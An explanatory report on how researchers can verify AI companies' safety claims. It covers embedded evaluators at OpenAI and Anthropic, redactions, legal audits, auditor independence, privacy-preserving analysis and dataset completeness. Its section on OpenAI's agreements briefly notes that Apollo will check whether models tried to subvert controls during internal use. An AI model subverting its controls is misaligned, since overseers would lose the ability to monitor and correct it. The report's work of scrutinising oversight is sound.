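*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives Apollo's team size and schedule, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

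METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, and METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed to a second assessment that would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire said no.

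Payment is less of a problem than critics might expect. Transluce says it accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR took no money from Anthropic for an assessment it published in November, but it used free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell access to their models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess.

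OpenAI's terms for assessors have improved since 2025. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included contract excerpts that required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. One excerpt counted the assessors' own work, and even the terms of the agreement, as confidential information. Under the 2026 terms, Transluce has editorial control and can describe the conditions it worked under. It still may not publish anything about internal-only models, however serious the finding, though the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report.

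Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Correcting a misleading safety statistic needs no such delay because, unlike publishing a security flaw, it puts nobody in danger.

### How redaction affects what readers can check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of the right to redact. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

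Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since the assessment was about how Anthropic develops models so quickly. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert who saw the same material might have reached a different conclusion, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

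METR's right to disclose the redactions mattered because without it the report would have looked much better supported than it was. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. For comparison, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can judge far more of that report's reasoning.

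An assessor can also tell readers what private material it used without revealing the contents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of an Anthropic risk report, lists a version of the report containing five passages that the public version omits, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An academic can at least see from such a list which kinds of evidence the reviewers did not receive.

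### Whether the assessors see deployment data

None of OpenAI's four agreements covers the records behind its public claims about ChatGPT users. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". Apollo will examine whether models have tried to subvert controls while in use by OpenAI's staff. This is deployment data of a kind, but it comes from employees rather than the public. Transluce will read transcripts from training and testing, and METR will receive records from a single training run.

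Anthropic has given METR broader access, which might include some customer records. But the internal data in the November assessment covered benchmarks, computing power for training, headcount and AI usage, none of which shows whether Claude harms its customers.

An academic therefore can't cite any of these arrangements as confirmation that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, or that a break reminder works. The arrangements could still help assess such claims later. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed on a plan for Transluce to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's internal tests miss manipulation, that would also be a reason to doubt safety claims that rest on those tests.

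### The evaluators' open letter

On September 18, 2026, soon after the two chief executives made their promises, a coalition called the AI Evaluator Forum published its conditions for embedded assessment. Its members include METR and the institute that Miles Brundage founded. Dozens of people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the letter asked for:

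- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as an internal assessor
- open access to the company's board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish
- protection from retaliation
- evaluators with different specialities and perspectives at each company

Anthropic comes close to meeting the first condition, at least for METR. OpenAI doesn't, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the assessors' narrow scopes and their lack of access to Slack, where employees talk. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

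OpenAI does better on access to the board, because Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, directly if necessary. Both companies also work with several kinds of evaluator. Anthropic's include METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Both companies can remove evidence, so neither has fully met the condition on publishing. Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition to judge, because an assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful even if nobody threatens them. OpenAI, for example, approves Transluce's embedded staff and decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests.

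### Whether employees can speak freely

Assessors depend on employees to tell them which records exist and what is wrong with those records. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 gave its employees a reason to be careful. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

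The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company can fairly punish an employee who leaks trade secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. But employees may become more cautious even without knowing who was right, and assessors may now hear less from them.

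Under rules that OpenAI set in November, Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, NPR reports. The rules could help because approved employees know they are allowed to talk, but they could also hurt because an employee with a complaint about the company can't raise it with Apollo in confidence.

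Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This helps keep rumors from being published as findings. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the lack of confirmation limits the conclusions.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects employees who report certain dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to act. It doesn't list outside assessors, so an employee who takes the same concern to METR may have much weaker protection.

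### Audits and reports required by law

Embedded assessment is voluntary, and the company can end it. By contrast, Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires every designated service to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The company must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises. Auditors judge whether the company met its duties under the DSA and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the company has a month to explain what it will do about the recommendations.

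These audits apply to ChatGPT too. Since OpenAI's duties begin around the start of 2027, the first audit should be complete about a year later. The company then has three months to publish the report, so the public may not see it until spring 2028. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the public version but must send the full report to the regulators.

A DSA auditor would examine whether OpenAI complied with the law, including whether it properly assessed the risks to minors and mental well-being and took reasonable steps to reduce them. A positive opinion wouldn't certify that a safety claim, such as a percentage in a company announcement, is true. But if OpenAI used that percentage to show that its safeguards work, the auditor would have good reason to check it, and the audit report should explain how.

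American states have focused on more extreme dangers. Since January 2026, California's law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours for such reports and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines under the New York law can reach $1 million for a first violation.

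These duties will produce little evidence about everyday harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot mishandled thousands of separate conversations about suicide, that would probably not meet the definition, even if more than 50 people died.

Illinois has gone further than either state with SB 315, which is the first law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Brundage's institute endorsed the bill (MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026)). If Illinois auditors concentrate on catastrophic risks, as California's rules do, academics will still need the DSA audits or their own access to check claims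 about teenagers and mental health.

### Whether a company can hire an independent auditor

The main objection to relying on these auditors and assessors is that the companies they check choose them and usually pay them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and has no power that Anthropic can't revoke. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

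METR has since reported that Anthropic removed most of its best evidence. An assessor anxious to please its host might have played this down, so the disclosure is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show what METR would do with a finding that threatened Anthropic's business. Refusing payment doesn't remove the pressure to please the host either, because an organisation whose reputation depends on inside access has a strong reason to keep it.

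Experience with financial audits suggests that auditors may lose their independence when they rely on the companies they audit for income. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, the year before it collapsed in an accounting scandal. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the consulting that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from executives to a committee of the board, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors.

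Companies still pay for their own audits, and the inspectors still find many poor ones. In 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors often choose riskier audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower, and a weak audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. But the public knows about these failures only because the inspectors check the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar inspection body for AI.

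The DSA has some of the same protections. An auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. But the company still picks the auditor, and no specialised body inspects DSA auditors' work the way the American board inspects financial audits.

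An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the best evidence of what happens when companies can't choose their own auditors. Factories there normally hired and paid their auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly placed some factories under a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

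The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. Smokestack readings are also easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI company. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that the way companies hire auditors can corrupt the results, and that this can be fixed. AI companies could pay into a fund that assigns their auditors, and a second team could re-label part of each auditor's sample.

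Even a flawed audit has some value, which depends on how often the auditor catches false claims. Suppose 30 of 100 safety claims are false, and an auditor approves all the true ones. If the auditor catches 80% of the false claims, 6 of the 76 approved claims are false, or about 8%. If the auditor catches only 20%, 24 of the 94 approved claims are false, or about 26%, which is only slightly below the original 30%.

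### Questions to ask of an audit report

- Which exact claim did the auditor test, and do the product, dates and users match those in the company's published figure?
- Did the auditor draw a sample from the original records, or accept totals that the company had calculated?
- Which data, models or employees did the auditor ask for and not get?
- Could employees approach the auditor without the company's knowledge?
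- What did the company remove from the report, and does any conclusion depend on it?
- Who chose the auditor, who paid, and does the auditor need the company's goodwill to keep working?
- Has this auditor ever published a finding that hurt the company?
- How likely is it that the auditor's method would have caught a false claim, and did anyone test it by planting errors?
- Which changes to the product, classifier or definitions would make the conclusion out of date, and has the company made any since?
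- Has a regulator or a second auditor checked the work with access to the same evidence?

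## Checking results while the raw records stay with the company

Outsiders can learn something from a company's conversation logs without receiving them. The company can publish totals from its own tools, run an outsider's code, add random noise to its figures so that they don't expose anyone, or supply a mathematical proof that it did a calculation correctly. These methods largely address the privacy objection, but they offer much less protection against a company leaving out inconvenient records, because the company assembles the dataset they all use.

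### Summaries from the company's own tools

Anthropic's system for summarising conversations, which it launched as Clio and now calls Anthropic Insights, is the best documented. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

1. Claude answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar answers into clusters.
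3. It discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
4. Claude writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster.
5. Claude rereads the descriptions and removes clusters that still reveal something private.

To test the system, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category. In a manual check, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their cluster. Both figures are about topics, but safety claims usually depend on judgements about a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the team never validated questions that ask Claude to make those judgements.

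Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a spring 2026 pilot with METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. Each group wrote its own questions and tried them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the questions on about 250,000 conversations per group. The researchers received only cluster descriptions and totals, which Anthropic has also published. Anthropic could review their drafts for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but it couldn't block a finding for being unflattering.

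The groups studied how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them, so the pilot didn't test a safety claim. A future group could use the same arrangement to measure how often Claude mentions a crisis line to someone who seems suicidal, but it would have to word its question carefully. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations, and questions that worked on WildChat sometimes failed on real traffic, which is less casual.

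Errors can also make the company look worse than it should. If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, and it can describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic strongly advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is, partly because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. It recommends fixed categories for counting, with an option for "nothing notable".

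Anthropic also removed or edited clusters covering 3 to 4% of the conversations in each study, including descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. Publishing those descriptions could help others do the same, but without them a researcher testing whether a safeguard resists misuse would lack the most relevant evidence.

The third step hides rare harms. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) sorted 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images into clusters and excluded those with fewer than 50 conversations. The same minimum in a sample of 250,000 would hide anything rarer than one conversation in 5,000, even if the clustering were perfect. Conversations showing signs of psychosis might well be that rare, since OpenAI found such signs in 0.01% of messages. A minimum can also exclude whole populations. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*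 (2026), a study of Microsoft's chatbot, left out every country with fewer than 50 users.

Anthropic plans to raise its minimum substantially, which will protect users better but also hide more of the rare harms. Its own safety staff run the tool without the minimum and can trace results back to accounts. In one such analysis, Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Outsiders who can't run the tool this way could still ask for the results.

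Privacy experts disagree about how well the filters work. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA*, using a local copy of Clio, that layered filters can still leak private details, and they argue that the audit doesn't rule this out. Urania, the system behind the Gemini study, offers a formal privacy guarantee instead.

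### Testing a company's published classifiers

OpenAI took a simpler approach for "How People Use ChatGPT", a 2025 study by its economists and David Deming of Harvard. Automated classifiers sorted messages into fixed categories, such as work or personal use, and no researcher read them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports a sample of 1.5 million conversations, all from consumer plans. A summary by the HBS AI Institute gives about 1.1 million, so the two figures may refer to different samples.

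The team compared the classifiers' labels with human labels on WildChat messages. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish how accurate the classifiers were on private traffic. OpenAI published its instructions to the classifiers, so outsiders could test them on other conversations.

For their own *How People Use ChatGPT*, the 2026 study of donated histories, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella ran OpenAI's instructions on a smaller OpenAI model, and one of them labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's answers. Cohen's kappa was 0.55, or moderate agreement, for OpenAI's division of conversations into asking, doing and expressing, and 0.82 for Anthropic's division into work, coursework and personal use.

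The classifier's weak point was "expressing", the category closest to emotional use. It caught 78% of the conversations that the human put in that category, but the human agreed with only 35% of the classifier's "expressing" labels. If the classifier gave that label to 20% of all conversations, the correct labels would cover only 7% of all conversations. Those would be 78% of the real cases, so the true share would be about 9%. A reader could therefore think emotional conversations were twice as common as they are.

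As with OpenAI's log analysis with the MIT Media Lab, outsiders can check the labels but have to trust the company's sampling and counting.

### Secure environments and outsiders' code

The company or an archive loads the data into a secure processing environment, where researchers log in and analyse individual records. Staff check each table before it leaves, for example to make sure no total covers just a few people. This arrangement reveals more than the others that keep the data in place, because researchers can read unusual cases and notice problems they hadn't thought to look for. They still have to trust that the company loaded everything it should have.

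If the company runs the environment, it also controls the pace of the work. The European Commission had this problem while investigating Google's search data, according to the trade publication PPC Land. In March 2025 the Commission asked for one week of Irish searches. It got access in July, found inconsistencies, and in September received a new dataset whose statistics it still considered inconsistent. In 2026, the Commission's outside experts waited eight weeks for usable access to data in Google's cloud environment, which at one point ran out of accounts. Google replied that it had never intended the system for privacy testing and that its own outside experts had used it without difficulty. An academic with a one-year grant and no legal powers would be in a much worse position than the Commission.

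Remote execution lets a researcher analyze the records without seeing them. The company provides artificial data with the same columns as the real data, and the researcher uses it to write and debug the analysis code. The company then reads the code to make sure it won't reveal anyone's conversations, runs it on the real records and returns the approved results.

OpenMined, a non-profit, builds software that lets outsiders check results while the raw records stay with the company. Kendrea Beers and Helen Toner describe two of its pilots in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). One, under the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against terrorist content online, let outside researchers study recommendation algorithms at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. In the other, Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute)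 tested a way to evaluate a model without the company revealing the model or the institute revealing its test questions. These pilots are good evidence that companies can answer outsiders' questions without handing over data, though they don't show that any chatbot company's safety figures are right.

The main advantage of remote execution for checking a safety claim is that outsiders can use their own definitions. A researcher could submit code that draws 10,000 random conversations, labels them with the researcher's own classifier rather than the company's, and returns only the counts. But the company would see the code before running it, and could refuse or delay the request. The researcher would also have to trust that the company ran the code unaltered on the full dataset.

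Artificial data can also hide problems, because they rarely contain the duplicates, missing dates and broken records found in a real log. Code that runs without errors on artificial data may silently drop thousands of real conversations. Researchers should have their code count the records at every step and return those counts with the results.

### Adding noise to protect individuals

Even a total can reveal private information about one person. If a company reports that 12 users at a small school discussed suicide, then reports 11 after one pupil leaves, anyone who knows who left can guess that this pupil had discussed suicide. Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to each published figure, as Facebook did with the data it shared through Social Science One.

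The guarantee has an exact definition. Take two datasets that are identical except that one includes a certain person and the other doesn't. A method is differentially private if, for every possible set of published results S,

probability of S with the person ≤ e^ε × probability of S without the person

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At an ε of 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including one person can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Someone who sees the result learns very little about whether that person is in the data.

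For a count of people, the usual method is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around a sharp peak at zero. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1, so the scale of the noise is 1/ε, or 10 when ε is 0.1. The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its scale, or about 14. The noise is the same size whether the true count is 50 or 5,000.

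| True count | Typical noise at ε = 0.1 | Typical noise at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28% of the count | 2.8% |
| 500 | 2.8% | 0.28% |
| 5,000 | 0.28% | 0.03% |

Noise therefore most affects the answers to safety questions about small groups. Suppose an update halves the weekly number of teenagers in one country who get a dangerous reply, from 50 to 25. If separate noise is added to each figure at an ε of 0.1, the published change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 66 to a rise of 16. About one time in 11, the published figures would show a rise. The same noise would be negligible if the numbers were 5,000 and 2,500.

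More detailed questions require more noise, because privacy losses add up when the same people appear in several published figures. If a company allows a total privacy loss (ε) of 0.1 for ten such figures, each gets only 0.01, and the typical noise in each rises from 14 to 141. If the company counts conversations and one person can contribute up to 20, it needs 20 times as much noise to hide that person. Researchers should ask for counts of people where they can, and pool several months of data if they don't need weekly figures.

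An ε of 0.1 is strict, and a company could choose a weaker setting for a very important question. It should publish its choice either way, so that outsiders know how much noise it added and can widen their margins of error to match. They can't make a similar correction for a minimum group size, because groups below the minimum have no published figures.

Differential privacy adds noise to published counts to limit what the public can learn about any one person. It doesn't establish that the counts were right beforehand. A company could also blame the noise for a small discrepancy between two reports when the cause might be missing data.

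### How anonymisation can remove the evidence

The dispute over Google's search data shows how much information a privacy filter can remove. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies, requires Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines. Google offered a dataset that included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed the identical text within 13 months.

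According to PPC Land, Google's privacy thresholds removed 90 to 100% of unique queries but only 30 to 40% of total search volume. The figures differ because a few popular searches make up most of the traffic, while most distinct queries are rare. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo put the loss at more than 99% of distinct queries, and that the Czech search engine Seznam considered about 2% of the unique data useful. Only one company ever took a licence, and it bought a small sample.

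A safety researcher would lose the same part of the data as Google's rivals do. People in a crisis often describe it at length and in their own words, so 30 other people will almost never have typed the same sentence. A filtered dataset could let researchers reliably count common searches about depression and still contain hardly any of the messages that show how a particular person was doing.

In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to use a different filter. The filter splits each query into parts, such as single words, names or addresses, and keeps the query if more than 50 signed-in users have searched for each part. This removes only 10 to 20% of unique queries. Google had proposed replacing rare queries with similar common ones, which would have turned "bus from dundrum to red cow" into "dundrum to red cow". The two are similar by a computer's measure, but the second no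 longer shows that the person wanted a bus.

Google raised a serious privacy objection. Its engineers said they had identified several people within two hours from data filtered with the Commission's draft method. The Commission replied that these were hand-picked worst cases and that Google had tested the data without the security controls that recipients must have. It also raised one of the thresholds. The final order relies partly on those controls, including separate computer systems, a ban on trying to identify users, and independent audits. Researchers could likewise accept tight restrictions on where and how they work in exchange for records that the company has filtered less.

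They shouldn't copy the Commission's filter itself for chatbot research, though. It drops the longest queries in each language and keeps only the first query of each session in Google's conversational AI Mode. In a chatbot log, those rules would remove many of the most detailed messages and everything a user wrote after the first message.

### Commitments and proofs

Cryptography can stop a company from secretly changing its data later. The company runs its records through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint as a "commitment". Changing even one letter in one conversation would produce a different fingerprint, and the fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the records. The sealed list of conversations that researchers can ask for in a data-access agreement does a similar job, but a third party has to keep it.

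The company can then answer a question about the committed data, such as how many conversations labeled "suicidal planning" received no crisis resource, and attach a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows mathematically that the answer is correct without revealing anything else about the data. Anyone can check it against the published fingerprint. If the proof is valid, the company ran that calculation on those records and got that answer.

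Suwan Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built a system of this kind, ZkAudit, in 2024. It lets a company commit to its data and its model, then prove its answers to an auditor's questions about either. They demonstrated it on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are far smaller than the models behind chatbots. Proving a count of existing labels takes little computation, but proving that a large language model assigned them correctly takes a lot. Also in 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving the labels for 250,000 conversations would take one machine about seven years. Newer methods are faster, but a company would probably still prove only its arithmetic and leave people to check a sample of the labels.

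Secure hardware is a cheaper alternative. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge, proposes running safety tests inside a sealed area of a processor that signs a statement of which program it ran. The audit costs little more than an ordinary run, but outsiders have to trust the hardware. In October 2025, academics demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the secret keys used to sign such statements. A company that hosts the audit in its own data centre has that access, so it would be much better to run the audit at a neutral site.

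None of these methods can show that the dataset was complete. If a chatbot gave 50 dangerous replies in a month and the company deleted 47 of those conversations before publishing the dataset's fingerprint, the company could still produce a valid proof that its records contained only three such replies. A proof also cannot show whether the label "suicidal planning" is sensibly defined.

Regular commitments would make cheating harder, because a company that published a fingerprint every day would have to decide what to delete before knowing which claims anyone would later question. It could compute the fingerprint with a Merkle tree, which combines the fingerprints of individual records in pairs until one remains. Users could then check that their conversations were included. Even with a billion records, each check would need only about 30 intermediate fingerprints.

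If 500 users each checked one random conversation and the company had left out 1% of all conversations at random, there would be a 99% chance that at least one user found a conversation missing. If it had left out only the worst one in 10,000, the chance would be about 5%, and probably lower in practice, since people who have been through a crisis, or their families, may be the least likely to check. Users also have a right to delete their conversations, so the company would need to log how many records it removed after each commitment and why.

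### Certificates from someone who reruns the code

A researcher who has worked with confidential data can't post the data online for others to check. The French service cascad, which the economists Christophe Hurlin and Christophe Pérignon founded in 2019, can check the results instead. The researcher sends cascad the paper, the code and instructions. A cascad reviewer gets access to the same confidential data, often through CASD, a French centre that gives researchers secure access to tax records and other official data. The reviewer reruns the code, compares the output with the tables and figures in the paper, and issues a certificate that describes any differences.

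Rerunning the original code catches more errors than readers might expect. In *Computational Reproducibility in Finance* (2024), Pérignon and colleagues reran code from 168 research teams that had all analysed the same data, and only 52% of more than 1,000 results came out exactly the same.

A reader can conclude from a clean certificate that someone without a stake in the result has confirmed that the published numbers follow from the code and data. The check only reproduces the numbers, so the certificate would still be clean if the code counted only explicit threats of suicide or the data left out teenagers.

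French tax records come from a government office that has no stake in an economist's results, but an AI company that asked for a certificate would supply both the claim and the data. A reviewer who started from a file the company had prepared would confirm only the last step of the work. To be worth much, the certificate should cover the extraction of the records from the original logs and include the dataset's fingerprint, so that anyone who later gets access can tell whether they have the same data.

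## Checking and reanalysing the data once access is granted

Researchers who receive a company's records should find out what is missing before they calculate anything, because every later result will have the same gap. Facebook left about half of its American users out of the data it gave to Social Science One, and nobody identified the error for about 18 months.

### How Facebook left out half of its American users

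Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One in 2018 to supply academics with data on the links that people saw and shared on Facebook. They expected this to take about two months, but it took twenty. They spent most of that time negotiating with Facebook, which sometimes argued that European privacy law and the company's settlement with American regulators ruled out sharing data on individuals, even without names. King and Persily disagreed, but they acknowledged that Facebook, unlike them, had been fined $5 billion after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic passed Facebook users' data to a political consultancy.

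The delay hurt scholars who had planned their research around the data. In *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*, Nelson (2019) reported that 83 of them had access to only part of the promised data, which made some approved projects impossible. That December, the European advisers of Social Science One signed a statement that called the situation untenable and asked for independent auditors to verify platforms' data, because every finding depended on trusting that the data were complete. One of the signatories was Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino in Italy.

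Facebook released the full dataset in February 2020. It covered 38 million links and gave the number of people in each age group, gender and country who had viewed, clicked or shared them. To protect privacy, Facebook added random noise to the counts and left out links with fewer than about 100 public shares. Evans and King (2022) warn in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* that such noise can weaken, exaggerate or even reverse a result, and they provide methods to correct for it.

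In August 2021, Facebook published a report on the most widely viewed content on its platform. Engadget's *Facebook has been giving misinformation researchers incomplete data* describes how Giglietto compared the report with the dataset Facebook had given researchers and found that they didn't match. Facebook then admitted that it had accidentally left American users with no detectable political leaning out of the dataset. These users made up about half of its US users, and researchers could not correct for their absence.

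Persily (2022), in *Testimony of Professor Nathaniel Persily*, says instead that Facebook's own data scientists discovered that a third of the US population was missing. The two figures are compatible, because half of Facebook's 220 million American users is 110 million people, or about a third of the population. Both accounts of the discovery may also be true, if Giglietto noticed the mismatch and Facebook's staff traced the cause.

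Social Science One shared the flawed data with at least 110 researchers, and dozens of papers relied on it, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, which quotes the Washington Post. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner added a notice to their published paper saying that its results covered only half of American users. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) quotes one member of the group as saying they "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data".

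Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021) had found an earlier clue in *Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, which compared the dataset with a panel of Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen recorded. In December 2018, 2.5% of the panel's clicks from Facebook went to fake-news sites, compared with 10% of clicks in Facebook's dataset. Most of the gap came from the 100-share rule. People are more likely to share fake news publicly than, say, a shopping page, so the dataset contained 84% of the fake-news links in the Nielsen sample, 50% of the other news links and only 23% of the rest.

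Of every 1,000 clicks in the panel, about 25 went to fake news, 240 to other news and 735 elsewhere. The rule keeps 84%, 50% and 23% of these, respectively, which leaves 21, 120 and 169. Fake news then makes up 21 of 310 clicks, or about 7%. By this rough calculation, the rule explains a rise from 2.5% to 7%, but not to 10%.

In *Addendum to: Research note* (2022), the same team repeated the work on Facebook's corrected data, and the 10% fell to 7%. The unexplained gap had probably been a sign of the missing users, so researchers should follow up even a modest mismatch with an outside source. The main finding held, though the corrected dataset overstated fake news by a factor of three rather than four. The error had also made Facebook look worse than it should have, which is evidence against one researcher's suspicion at the time that the company was deliberately undermining the research.

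### Comparing the records with an outside source

Researchers can't expect a company to guarantee that its data are complete. In a codebook, the American National Election Studies (ANES, 2023) warns users of its linked Facebook data that Meta gives no warranty of the data's accuracy or completeness.

The easiest comparison is with a total that the company published for another purpose, such as its number of weekly users. Both figures have to use the same definitions, which can change. Meta later changed how it counted links and domains in its *Widely Viewed Content Report*, the series that Giglietto used, although it published one edition with both methods. A fault in the company's systems could also affect both the total and the research data.

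Researchers can check a company's figures against data from a panel of users. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) compared Facebook's report with the news feeds of its own panel. It found a similar top 20 when it ranked sites by how many people had seen them, as Facebook did. But when it ranked them by how often they appeared, many sensationalist sites placed above mainstream news, so the results depended on the choice of measure.

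Users' own records also let researchers check for specific missing items. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, took about 260,000 videos from donated viewing histories and requested the details of each through TikTok's research tool. It returned nothing for 70,239 of them. About 36% of the missing videos had been deleted or were private. The team recovered another 18% by repeating the requests, because the tool sometimes dropped public videos when the same request included a deleted one. The remaining 46%, one in eight of the original videos, were public but unavailable through the tool. They included advertisements, TikTok's own announcements and every video from certain accounts. If the team had stopped after its first attempt, it would have blamed TikTok for more than twice as many missing videos as it should have.

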